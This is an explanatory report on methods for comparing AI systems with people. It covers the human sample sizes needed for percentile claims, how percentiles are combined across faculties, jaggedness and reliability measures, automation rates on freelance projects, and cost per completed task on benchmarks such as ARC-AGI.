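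Some researchers are trying to raise the standards for comparing AI with people. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) says that a surprising number of tests of "human-like" AI use no human data, and calls for samples large enough for others to replicate the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to explain how they recruited people and how the human test differed from the AI's. It asks developers who have no human scores to explain why and to justify any comparison they use instead.

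Even a carefully built human baseline can rest on very few people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and those working on the same task had equal time and computing budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline". If only two experts attempt a task and they are drawn at random from their field, the better one will be at about the 67th percentile of that field on average. A system that beats the baseline on such a task has beaten a good expert, but not necessarily an outstanding one.

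### How many people a claim requires

If a system beats everyone in a random sample of 299 people, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it is above the 99th percentile of the whole population. If at least 1% of the population were as good as the system or better, each person drawn would have at most a 99% chance of being worse than the system, and the chance that all n people drawn were worse would be at most 0.99^n. This bound falls to 5% at n ≈ 298.1, so the sample must contain at least 299 people.

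The same calculation works for other percentiles:

| Percentile to establish | People the system must beat, without a loss |
|---|---|
| 50th | 5 |
| 90th | 29 |
| 99th | 299 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 |

Each additional nine in the percentile, such as moving from the 99th to the 99.9th, multiplies the required sample by about ten. A loss also increases it: if one person beats the system, the tester must test 473 people instead of 299 to establish the 99th percentile with the same confidence.

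If a system beats everyone in a random sample of n people, we can be 95% confident that it is better than at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of the population. CheXNet, which reads chest X-rays, did better on one measure than all four radiologists in its test. Even if those four were a random sample of radiologists, the result would show only that CheXNet was above the 47th percentile. Beating two experts would establish only the 22nd percentile.

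These are the best cases, because the calculation assumes that the tester draws people at random from the stated population and that each score reflects a person's true ability. Most studies instead use volunteers, colleagues or paid online workers. On a short test, luck will also make some people score above the system when their true ability is below it, or the reverse.

No sample can establish the level 5 standard of outperforming 100% of humans, because someone outside the sample might be better. If a system beat all of a million randomly chosen adults, the tester could be 95% confident that no more than about three adults in a million were as good. Among the world's roughly six billion adults, that could still be about 18,000 people.

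Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample on every faculty. They noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and that the maximum can depend on whether one exceptional person took part. The top profile they describe is therefore the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They would still want to scrutinize a system that reached it before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do.

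Chess avoids the problem because tournaments have already identified the best players, so a tester can choose them from the rating list instead of relying on a random sample. The same is true of a few other activities with open competitions and public rankings. But nobody knows who is best in the world at summarising a contract or calming an angry customer. For most ordinary work, "better than every person" is therefore a guess based on how far the system is ahead of the people who took the test.

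### Above the best person

Percentiles stop distinguishing between systems once they pass the best person. Take a chess program with a true strength of 2850, just above Magnus Carlsen's 2804. It should score about 57% against Carlsen, and it outperforms 100% of living players. Now take a second program rated 3713, which is 863 points higher. By the Elo formula, the first program's expected score against the second is

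1/(1 + 10^(863/400)) = 1/(1 + 143.7) ≈ 0.7%,

or about one point in 145 games. Both programs are at level 5 and have the same percentile. A forecaster who tracked only percentiles would see a change when the first program overtook Carlsen by 46 points, and nothing at all during the next 863.

Elo ratings have no such ceiling because programs can earn them against each other. Most tasks don't have opponents, so researchers have looked for other ways to extend the top of the scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the difficulty of questions by how few people can answer them. They use 18 scales for different kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A question is at level 3, for example, if at least 95% of groups of 1,000 people would include someone who answers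 it correctly, but groups of 100 would fall short of 95%. This means between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer it. Each level up makes success about ten times rarer, so the scale separates one person in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, who are less than a tenth of a point apart in percentiles.

Zhou and colleagues set these levels largely by rule of thumb, and had a language model apply them to each question. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to tie the levels to real human results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. None of those tests was taken by a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers gave language models each question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate, and asked the models to estimate the success rate for the whole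 world.

Nobody knows the true worldwide rates, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models results from one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. On one set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. This is a reason to doubt estimates that cover many countries.

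Romero and colleagues also found that one step up in difficulty reduces success by different amounts on different scales. A step made success about 32 times rarer when the difficulty came from the volume of material, about 5 times rarer for knowledge, and hardly rarer for comprehension. Until someone corrects for this, "level 4" in one ability is not equivalent to "level 4" in another.

Even a perfectly calibrated scale of this kind is limited by the number of people. With about eight billion alive, the success rate for a question that only one person can answer is just under ten factors of ten below the rate for a question that everyone can answer. Human success rates can't rank questions that no one can answer, so a tester needs another way to rank their difficulty.

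### Better than a whole field

People can do far more together than any of them can alone, so comparing a system with groups sets a much higher standard than comparing it with the best individual. Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work, comparable to the output of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also be at least about ten times faster, so it would have a year or less.

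Genewein and colleagues chose groups partly because it is hard to say what counts as one AI system. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be odd to compare those with one person. The group of people may organise itself however it likes, so if one brilliant member would do better than a committee, that person's result counts. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They decided against this because people who use AI well might still improve its performance far into the range of superintelligence, and because readers might take the definition to mean that people had become unnecessary.

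Google DeepMind researchers have published two different standards for ASI. Levels of AGI classifies a general system as an ASI if it outperforms every individual. Such a system might still fall short of Genewein and colleagues' standard, because thousands of specialists can divide up a problem that none of them could solve alone. Forecasts of when ASI will arrive could differ by years depending on which standard the forecaster uses.

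Unsolved problems offer a partial test of the higher standard. If many specialists have worked on a problem for decades without success, a system that solves it has outperformed all of them on that problem, and no one has to recruit a sample of people for comparison. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent AI results in mathematics, including OpenAI's proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The test is only partial because few mathematical problems have had tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on them, and because an ASI would have to do as well in virtually every other field.

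## Better at how many tasks: combining percentiles across domains

A system can beat every living mathematician at one problem without being superhuman at "most tasks". To check a claim about most tasks, evaluators have to choose which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and how many the system must pass, and any of these choices can change whether the claim holds.

The choice of list matters because there is no natural rule for what counts as one task. Suppose a system is better than most people at mathematics but worse than most at remembering conversations and reading maps. On a list of those three tasks, it passes one. If the tester splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, the same system passes four of six, or "most" of them. Existing lists also differ in length. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman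 and colleagues, 2026) mentions an American list of 232 work activities, a European list of about 14,000 skills, and psychological schemes with ten to twenty broad abilities.

The Levels of AGI scale does not set the share of tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues consider a rule such as "at least 90% of the tasks" but "hesitate to specify" a figure. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They want testers to keep adding tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train a system to the test, but scores from different years would then refer to different sets of tasks.

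### Ten faculties

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, the one that compares systems with a broad sample of educated adults, keeps its list short. Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties:

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sounds and text |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
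| Learning | acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing one's own limits and noticing one's own mistakes |
| Executive functions | planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | interpreting other people and responding appropriately |

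The system first takes many tests of each faculty, in varied formats. The questions stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party audits the results. The human sample then takes the same tests under the same conditions. Finally, the researchers plot the system's ten percentiles as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues do not weight the faculties or calculate an overall score. They interpret a profile mainly by its lowest points. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. They would not treat even the most demanding profile, the 99th percentile on all ten, as conclusive.

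Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can apply the whole framework yet. The faculties also overlap. Problem solving relies heavily on planning and reasoning, which belong to other faculties on the list, so a system that plans badly will score lower on at least two faculties. This double counting would distort an average more than it would distort a rule based on the lowest score.

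### How rare is an all-round person?

Very few people are at the 99th percentile on ten different abilities. The number depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If they were independent, half of all people would be above the median on the first, half of those would also be above the median on the second, and so on, leaving (1/2)^10, or one person in 1,024, above the median on all ten.

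In fact, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Burnell and colleagues give no correlations for their faculties, so the following calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two scores always rise and fall together. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A person's score on ability i can then take the form

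Xᵢ = (S + Zᵢ) / √2,

where S is a general strength that helps with everything and Zᵢ is a strength specific to that ability. S and the ten Zs are independent draws from the same standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The person is above the median on all ten abilities if every Zᵢ is greater than −S, that is, if −S is the lowest of the eleven values. Since −S and the Zs are random draws from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is 1/11.

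For a higher standard t, every Zᵢ must exceed t√2 − S. If S has the value s, the chance of this for one ability is Φ(s − t√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The chance for all ten is the tenth power of that, and averaging over everyone gives

P = ∫ φ(s) × Φ(s − t√2)^10 ds,

where φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s. The 99th percentile is at t = 2.326, and numerical integration gives P ≈ 0.0000094, or about one person in 106,000.

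| Standard to reach on all ten abilities | If the abilities are unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in about 620 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in about 106,000 |

The answer depends heavily on the correlation between domains. At 0.7, about one person in 5,500 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten domains, so a sample of 1,000 adults would probably still not include one. Reaching the 99th percentile in each domain is therefore a much higher standard than being in the top 1% overall. With correlations of 0.5, someone at the 99th percentile on the average of the ten scores is typically at about the 96th percentile on each.

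Yet a system could meet this standard and still lose to many people at something. Under the same assumptions, if a system were exactly at the 99th percentile on every faculty, about one adult in 15 would beat it on at least one. That group might include the specialists whose work the system was supposed to do.

Similarly, Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a system only just above the median on each one outperforms about one person in 11 on all ten. About one in 11 outperforms the system on all ten, and everyone else is better than it on some faculties and worse on others.

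### One profile, several verdicts

Consider an imaginary system with these percentiles:

| Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Problem solving | 99 |
| Reasoning | 99 |
| Generation | 98 |
| Memory | 95 |
| Executive functions | 93 |
| Attention | 92 |
| Social cognition | 91 |
| Metacognition | 40 |
| Learning | 30 |
| Perception | 20 |

The system's ten percentile scores average 75.7, which would make it Competent on the Levels of AGI scale, where Competent starts at the 50th percentile and Expert at the 90th. Judged by its lowest score, 20, it is below Competent. If it has to reach a level on most faculties, and "most" means more than half, it is an Expert, because it reaches the 90th percentile on seven of the ten. If it has to reach a level on nine of the ten, it is below Competent again, because its ninth-best score is 30.

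Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses. It also treats all percentile steps as equal. Moving from the 20th to the 28th percentile in perception raises the average by as much as moving from the 91st to the 99th in social cognition, although the second gain in score is nearly four times as large if scores follow a bell curve.

The best rule for combining percentiles depends on how people will use the system. If they can give the tasks it does badly to someone else, the share of tasks it does well is the most useful figure. If it has to do a whole job alone, its success may depend on its weakest necessary ability. For example, a system that reasons very well but misreads the drawings cannot run a building project. The average across tasks is convenient for tracking progress, but it is a poor guide to how well the system will do in either case.

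### Measuring jaggedness

The imaginary system has a jagged profile, as GPT-5 did. The paper on jaggedness treats an AGI level as a minimum that all of a system's abilities reach, with its strengths well above it. This is closer to the minimum rule than the original scale's "most tasks" wording is.

To measure the spikes, Morris, Altman and colleagues convert each result into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the system is above or below the human average:

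z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

Each z-score is limited to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one very large lead over people, like a chess program's, doesn't outweigh the results on all other tasks. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks. It is 0 if a system has the same z-score on every task.

One worked example compares two of Google's older models. On a competition mathematics exam, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, for a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 on the exam and 0.47 on the puzzles, and an index of 0.91. It did better than the earlier model on both tasks but improved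 more on the puzzles, so its profile was less jagged.

The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The human groups also differ, because the paper treats the mathematics competitors as experts but compares the puzzle scores with those of ordinary people. Against ordinary adults on both tasks, the older model would probably look even more jagged. The index also does not measure overall performance. A system that is equally bad at everything scores 0, so the index is useful only alongside the profile or the average.

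Morris, Altman and colleagues hypothesise that highly jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, who can cover the systems' weak points. They suggest that a smoother system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes better value than human labour, and then replace people rapidly. They also expect that a jagged system could transform particular industries if its strengths happened to match the work.

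### Margins over groups of experts

Percentiles can't show how far a system is ahead of the best person, and they are awkward for comparisons with teams. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses margins instead. The scale is named after Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can extract, but it does not rank AI systems by energy.

For superintelligence, the scale compares a system with groups of human experts, or with the best existing software, under the same conditions. The tester divides the tasks into families and calculates a standardised margin for each:

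m = (system's average quality − experts' average quality) / (s / √n).

Here n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences in quality. The system counts as superhuman in a family if m is at least a threshold chosen in advance, such as 2. It needs to reach that threshold in at least 95% of families and meet other conditions, such as those on cost and self-improvement.

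This has two advantages over "better than people at virtually all tasks". It gives "virtually all" a number, and it prevents a tester from counting a tiny lead that could be luck. But m measures how sure we are that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the system's average quality is 0.02 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and that s is 0.1. With 25 tasks in the family, m is 0.02/(0.1/5) = 1, and the family doesn't count. With 100 tasks, m is 0.02/(0.1/10) = 2, and the family counts even though the system hasn't improved. A tester could make almost any small but real lead count by adding more tasks. Dividing the lead by s alone would avoid this, because the result wouldn't grow with the number of tasks.

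The pass mark is also unclear. One line of the definition requires a sufficient margin in every family, which would make the 95% figure redundant. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the figure "as a reminder", but a later proof relies on 95% being enough. With 40 families, a system could fail two under the 95% rule but none if every family is required.

The scale also has an overall score that penalises jagged profiles. It is a weighted geometric mean of ten measures, such as planning, memory and output per dollar. With equal weights, this is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A zero on any measure makes the total zero. The imaginary system's ten percentiles have a geometric mean of about 67 and an ordinary average of about 76. The geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the minimum, but it offers no natural pass mark.

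### Getting it right every time

All these rules start from a score on each task, usually an average over attempts. A system may do a task well most of the time and still fail too often for anyone to rely on it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

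| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

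If errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 answers right only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers to the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers, and the other three produced 11 in total. A tester who chose only one of those three would have missed the problem.

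Kelly and colleagues made the exam hard for models by keeping only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and only families whose original question at least three people out of four had solved. Even so, the people got 90.8% of those original questions right, and twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single tries. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure for answering correctly 16 times in a row. Someone with an independent 9.2% chance of error each time would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The exam shows that models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but not whether they are less reliable than people.

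It also provides good evidence that models' abilities are uneven in a different way from people's. In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers chose the final set, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, with 76% right, and best on vision, with 84%. On the final set, the models' scores ranged from 98% on mathematics and procedures down to 83% on vision. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

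*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains mathematically why an average can mislead users. In this model, an AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. A question asked at random is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one because wide gaps take up more room. If half the gaps are 1 unit long and half are 9 units long, the average gap is 5 units, but 90% of questions land in a long one, so the average gap around a question is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 9) = 8.2 units. Larger models have correct answers at more points, which improves the average but doesn't remove the unevenness. Users who can tell when an answer is likely to be unreliable can still benefit from a system that would be a bad choice for someone who trusts it blindly.

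### From test scores to paid work

Most paid work consists of long projects in which one serious flaw can make the result unusable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a test built from 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in areas such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

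An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did. Trained evaluators then compare the two results and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. They make one overall judgement because detailed checklists often missed important flaws. For example, a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

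In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% on paid projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the model released in November 2026, lists a rate of 41.3% for that model and about 18% to 21% for the others. Progress has been very fast, but paid projects remain harder than exams. The same page gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

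Compounding errors are one plausible reason for the gap. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, will finish a 40-step project without a mistake only 45% of the time. A good agent can raise that figure by checking and correcting its work, so a model's score on short questions doesn't determine its automation rate.

An automation rate of 41% applies only to the projects tested, not to all remote work. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involved talking to clients, physical labour or waiting weeks to see whether it had succeeded. The rate also isn't a percentile, because the comparison for each project is with the one professional who did it, who might be among the best in the field or merely adequate.

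The weighting of tasks also matters, because the automation rate counts a small logo and a large architectural model equally. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent could reach an automation rate of 50% by completing the cheapest 120. That work would be worth at most $24,000, or a sixth of the roughly $144,000 that the whole set is worth. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate the dollar value of the projects an agent completes, which better measures how much paid work AI can take over.

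## Better at what cost: price per completed task

An agent that can complete $24,000 worth of freelance projects will take over that work only if running it costs less than paying the freelancers. Percentiles, averages and automation rates don't include this cost. The omission became hard to ignore in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did very well on a set of puzzles but cost more to run than anyone would pay to have them solved.

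### One run, three prices

The ARC Prize foundation runs the puzzle tests that François Chollet designed. Each puzzle in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs of an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run produced 5.7 billion tokens (word fragments), or 57 million per puzzle.

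ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The cost of o3 is harder to determine because OpenAI later released a different version, so the tested one never had a list price. Many people still quote a figure of about $3,000 a puzzle, which follows from the first prices ARC Prize published. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for a small run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and a note that the large runs took roughly 172 times as much computation. Multiplying $17 by 172 gives about $2,900 a puzzle.

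In March 2025, ARC Prize repriced the runs at the rate for o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model. On that basis, the news site Data Phoenix estimated the small run at around $200 a puzzle, which implies about $34,000 for the large one. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. Its current figures are $26 a puzzle for the small run and $4,560 for the large one, which is about 900 times what it paid a person per puzzle.

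The computation and answers stayed the same, but the estimated price varied by a factor of twelve. A token price covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity, and the seller can change it at any time.

The average cost per puzzle also doesn't show how much the last few points cost. On the 100 unpublished puzzles, going from six attempts to 1,024 raised the score by 11.8 points and increased the bill from $2,680 to $456,000. Each additional puzzle solved therefore cost about $38,000.

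### Counting failures and checking

A buyer cares about the cost of a result that is good enough to use. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the chance that it is acceptable is p, then

cost per completed task = (a + v) / p.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, one acceptable result takes 1/p attempts on average, and the buyer pays a + v for each attempt. The simplest comparison is with a person's hourly wage w times the hours h that the task takes them. The system is cheaper if p is greater than (a + v)/(w × h).

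Excluding the cost of checking, o3's small run cost about $35 per solved puzzle and its large run about $5,200. A person who was paid $5 per puzzle attempted and solved half of them would cost $10 per solved puzzle.

A system's percentile has no place of its own in the formula. It matters only if better work is more likely to be acceptable. Suppose a bookkeeper takes three hours to reconcile a month's accounts, at $40 an hour, and that checking a machine's version takes half an hour at the same wage. Two imaginary systems offer to do the job:

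| | Percentile among bookkeepers | One attempt | One check | Chance it is acceptable | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95th | $150 | $20 | 85% | $200 |
| System B | 40th | $1 | $20 | 50% | $42 |
| Bookkeeper | 50th | $120 | none | assumed certain | $120 |

System A does better work than 95% of bookkeepers but costs more per completed task than an average one. This would be true even if the bookkeeper's work also needed a $20 check and passed only 90% of the time, which would raise the bookkeeper's price to (120 + 20)/0.9 = $156 per completed task. System B does worse work than most bookkeepers and fails half the time, but it costs far less per completed task because each failed attempt costs so little.

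System B's advantage depends on its work being quick to check. If a check took two hours, system B would cost (1 + 80)/0.5 = $162 per completed task, more than the cost of a bookkeeper whose work the firm trusts. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as finding a bug that makes a program crash. Others, such as judging whether a legal opinion has missed a relevant case, can take nearly as long to check as to do.

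The formula can understate the cost in two ways. It assumes that the check catches every bad result, although one missed error in a set of accounts could cost more than years of bookkeeping. It also assumes that each retry has a fresh chance of success, but the models that took Kelly and colleagues' exam failed some questions on every attempt, so retrying those would only have added to the cost.

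### Scores and costs in late 2026

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but takes more reasoning steps. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and that the best entry in its annual competition scored 24% at $0.20. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

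The competition limits what an entry can spend by requiring it to run without internet access on fixed hardware for a fixed time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. If renting each processor cost a dollar an hour, the run would cost $48. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

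ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a scoring rule that rewards efficiency, measured by the number of actions a player takes. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / system's actions)²,

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

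Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. A perfect score could therefore cost any amount. To account for this, ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A note there says the plot includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize has since published results from much more expensive runs.

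Some of those are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran the model in two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to a task. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Dividing the cost of each run by the 55 games in the test set gives these costs per game:

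| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider's: score | Provider's: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper overall, most likely because the model wasted fewer moves, and each move uses tokens. A buyer who compared only the cost per move would probably have chosen the wrong setting.

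ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. At that minimum success rate of 20%, a completed game costs 12.78/0.2 + 5 = $69. At a 60% success rate, it costs $26. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $342 a game, about five to thirteen times as much as a person. Yet at maximum effort in the provider's harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it learned the games from less experience than people needed.

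A specialised system can be far cheaper. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run cost $18, compared with $18,817 for GPT-6 Astra's best run. The two systems faced different sets of games. The $18 also leaves out the work of designing the entry, which Frieder built for this competition. A company could spread that design cost thinly over a million similar tasks, but not over a few dozen different ones.

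### What agents cost on longer work

Puzzles take minutes, while much paid work takes hours or days. METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour time horizon and running it on a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

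Ord read these costs off a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. The models' lowest costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, so AI might be able to do a task well before it was affordable.

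Ord warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. The chart also has a larger problem: it shows spending limits, and an agent rarely uses its whole limit. Raising the limit lengthens the measured horizon partly because the agent can then complete a few tasks much longer than the horizon, which require the extra spending. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of a typical task. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29 at public token prices.

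The same data give a much lower estimate for agents in general. Successful runs on tasks near a model's horizon cost a median of about 3% of what a person would charge, and that percentage did not rise as newer models took on longer tasks. This estimate is probably closer to what a buyer would pay for work that agents can already do, though it may be somewhat low because agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Ord's figures are better read as upper limits.

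Even at 3%, failures and checking can make an agent more expensive than a person. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, so that its success rate halves with every two hours of task length. Suppose also that an attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the task and checking it costs another 10%. At $120 an hour for the person:

| Length of task | Chance of success | Person | Agent, per completed task |
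|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $240 | $62 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $480 | $250 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | $960 | $1,997 |

The agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 5.9 hours. Free inference would raise that limit only to about 6.6 hours, while doubling the agent's horizon would raise it to 11.8. On long tasks, reliability can therefore matter much more than the price of computation. If an eight-hour job can be split into shorter pieces, splitting it and checking each piece would help.

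### How fast prices fall

Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and Emberson and Roodman (2026) found an average factor of 13 across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, so prices can drop faster than the cost of computation.

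For the cost of computation alone, Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious rate. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the computation a task needs by a factor of about 3. Together these make a fixed workload 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they reduce to 4. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 billion/4ⁿ after n years:

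| Years from now | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 6 | $244,000 |
| 8 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $954 |

The same millionfold fall would take about five and a half years at a rate of 13 times a year. Ten years is a long time to extend either trend, and the estimates of price falls go back only to 2023.

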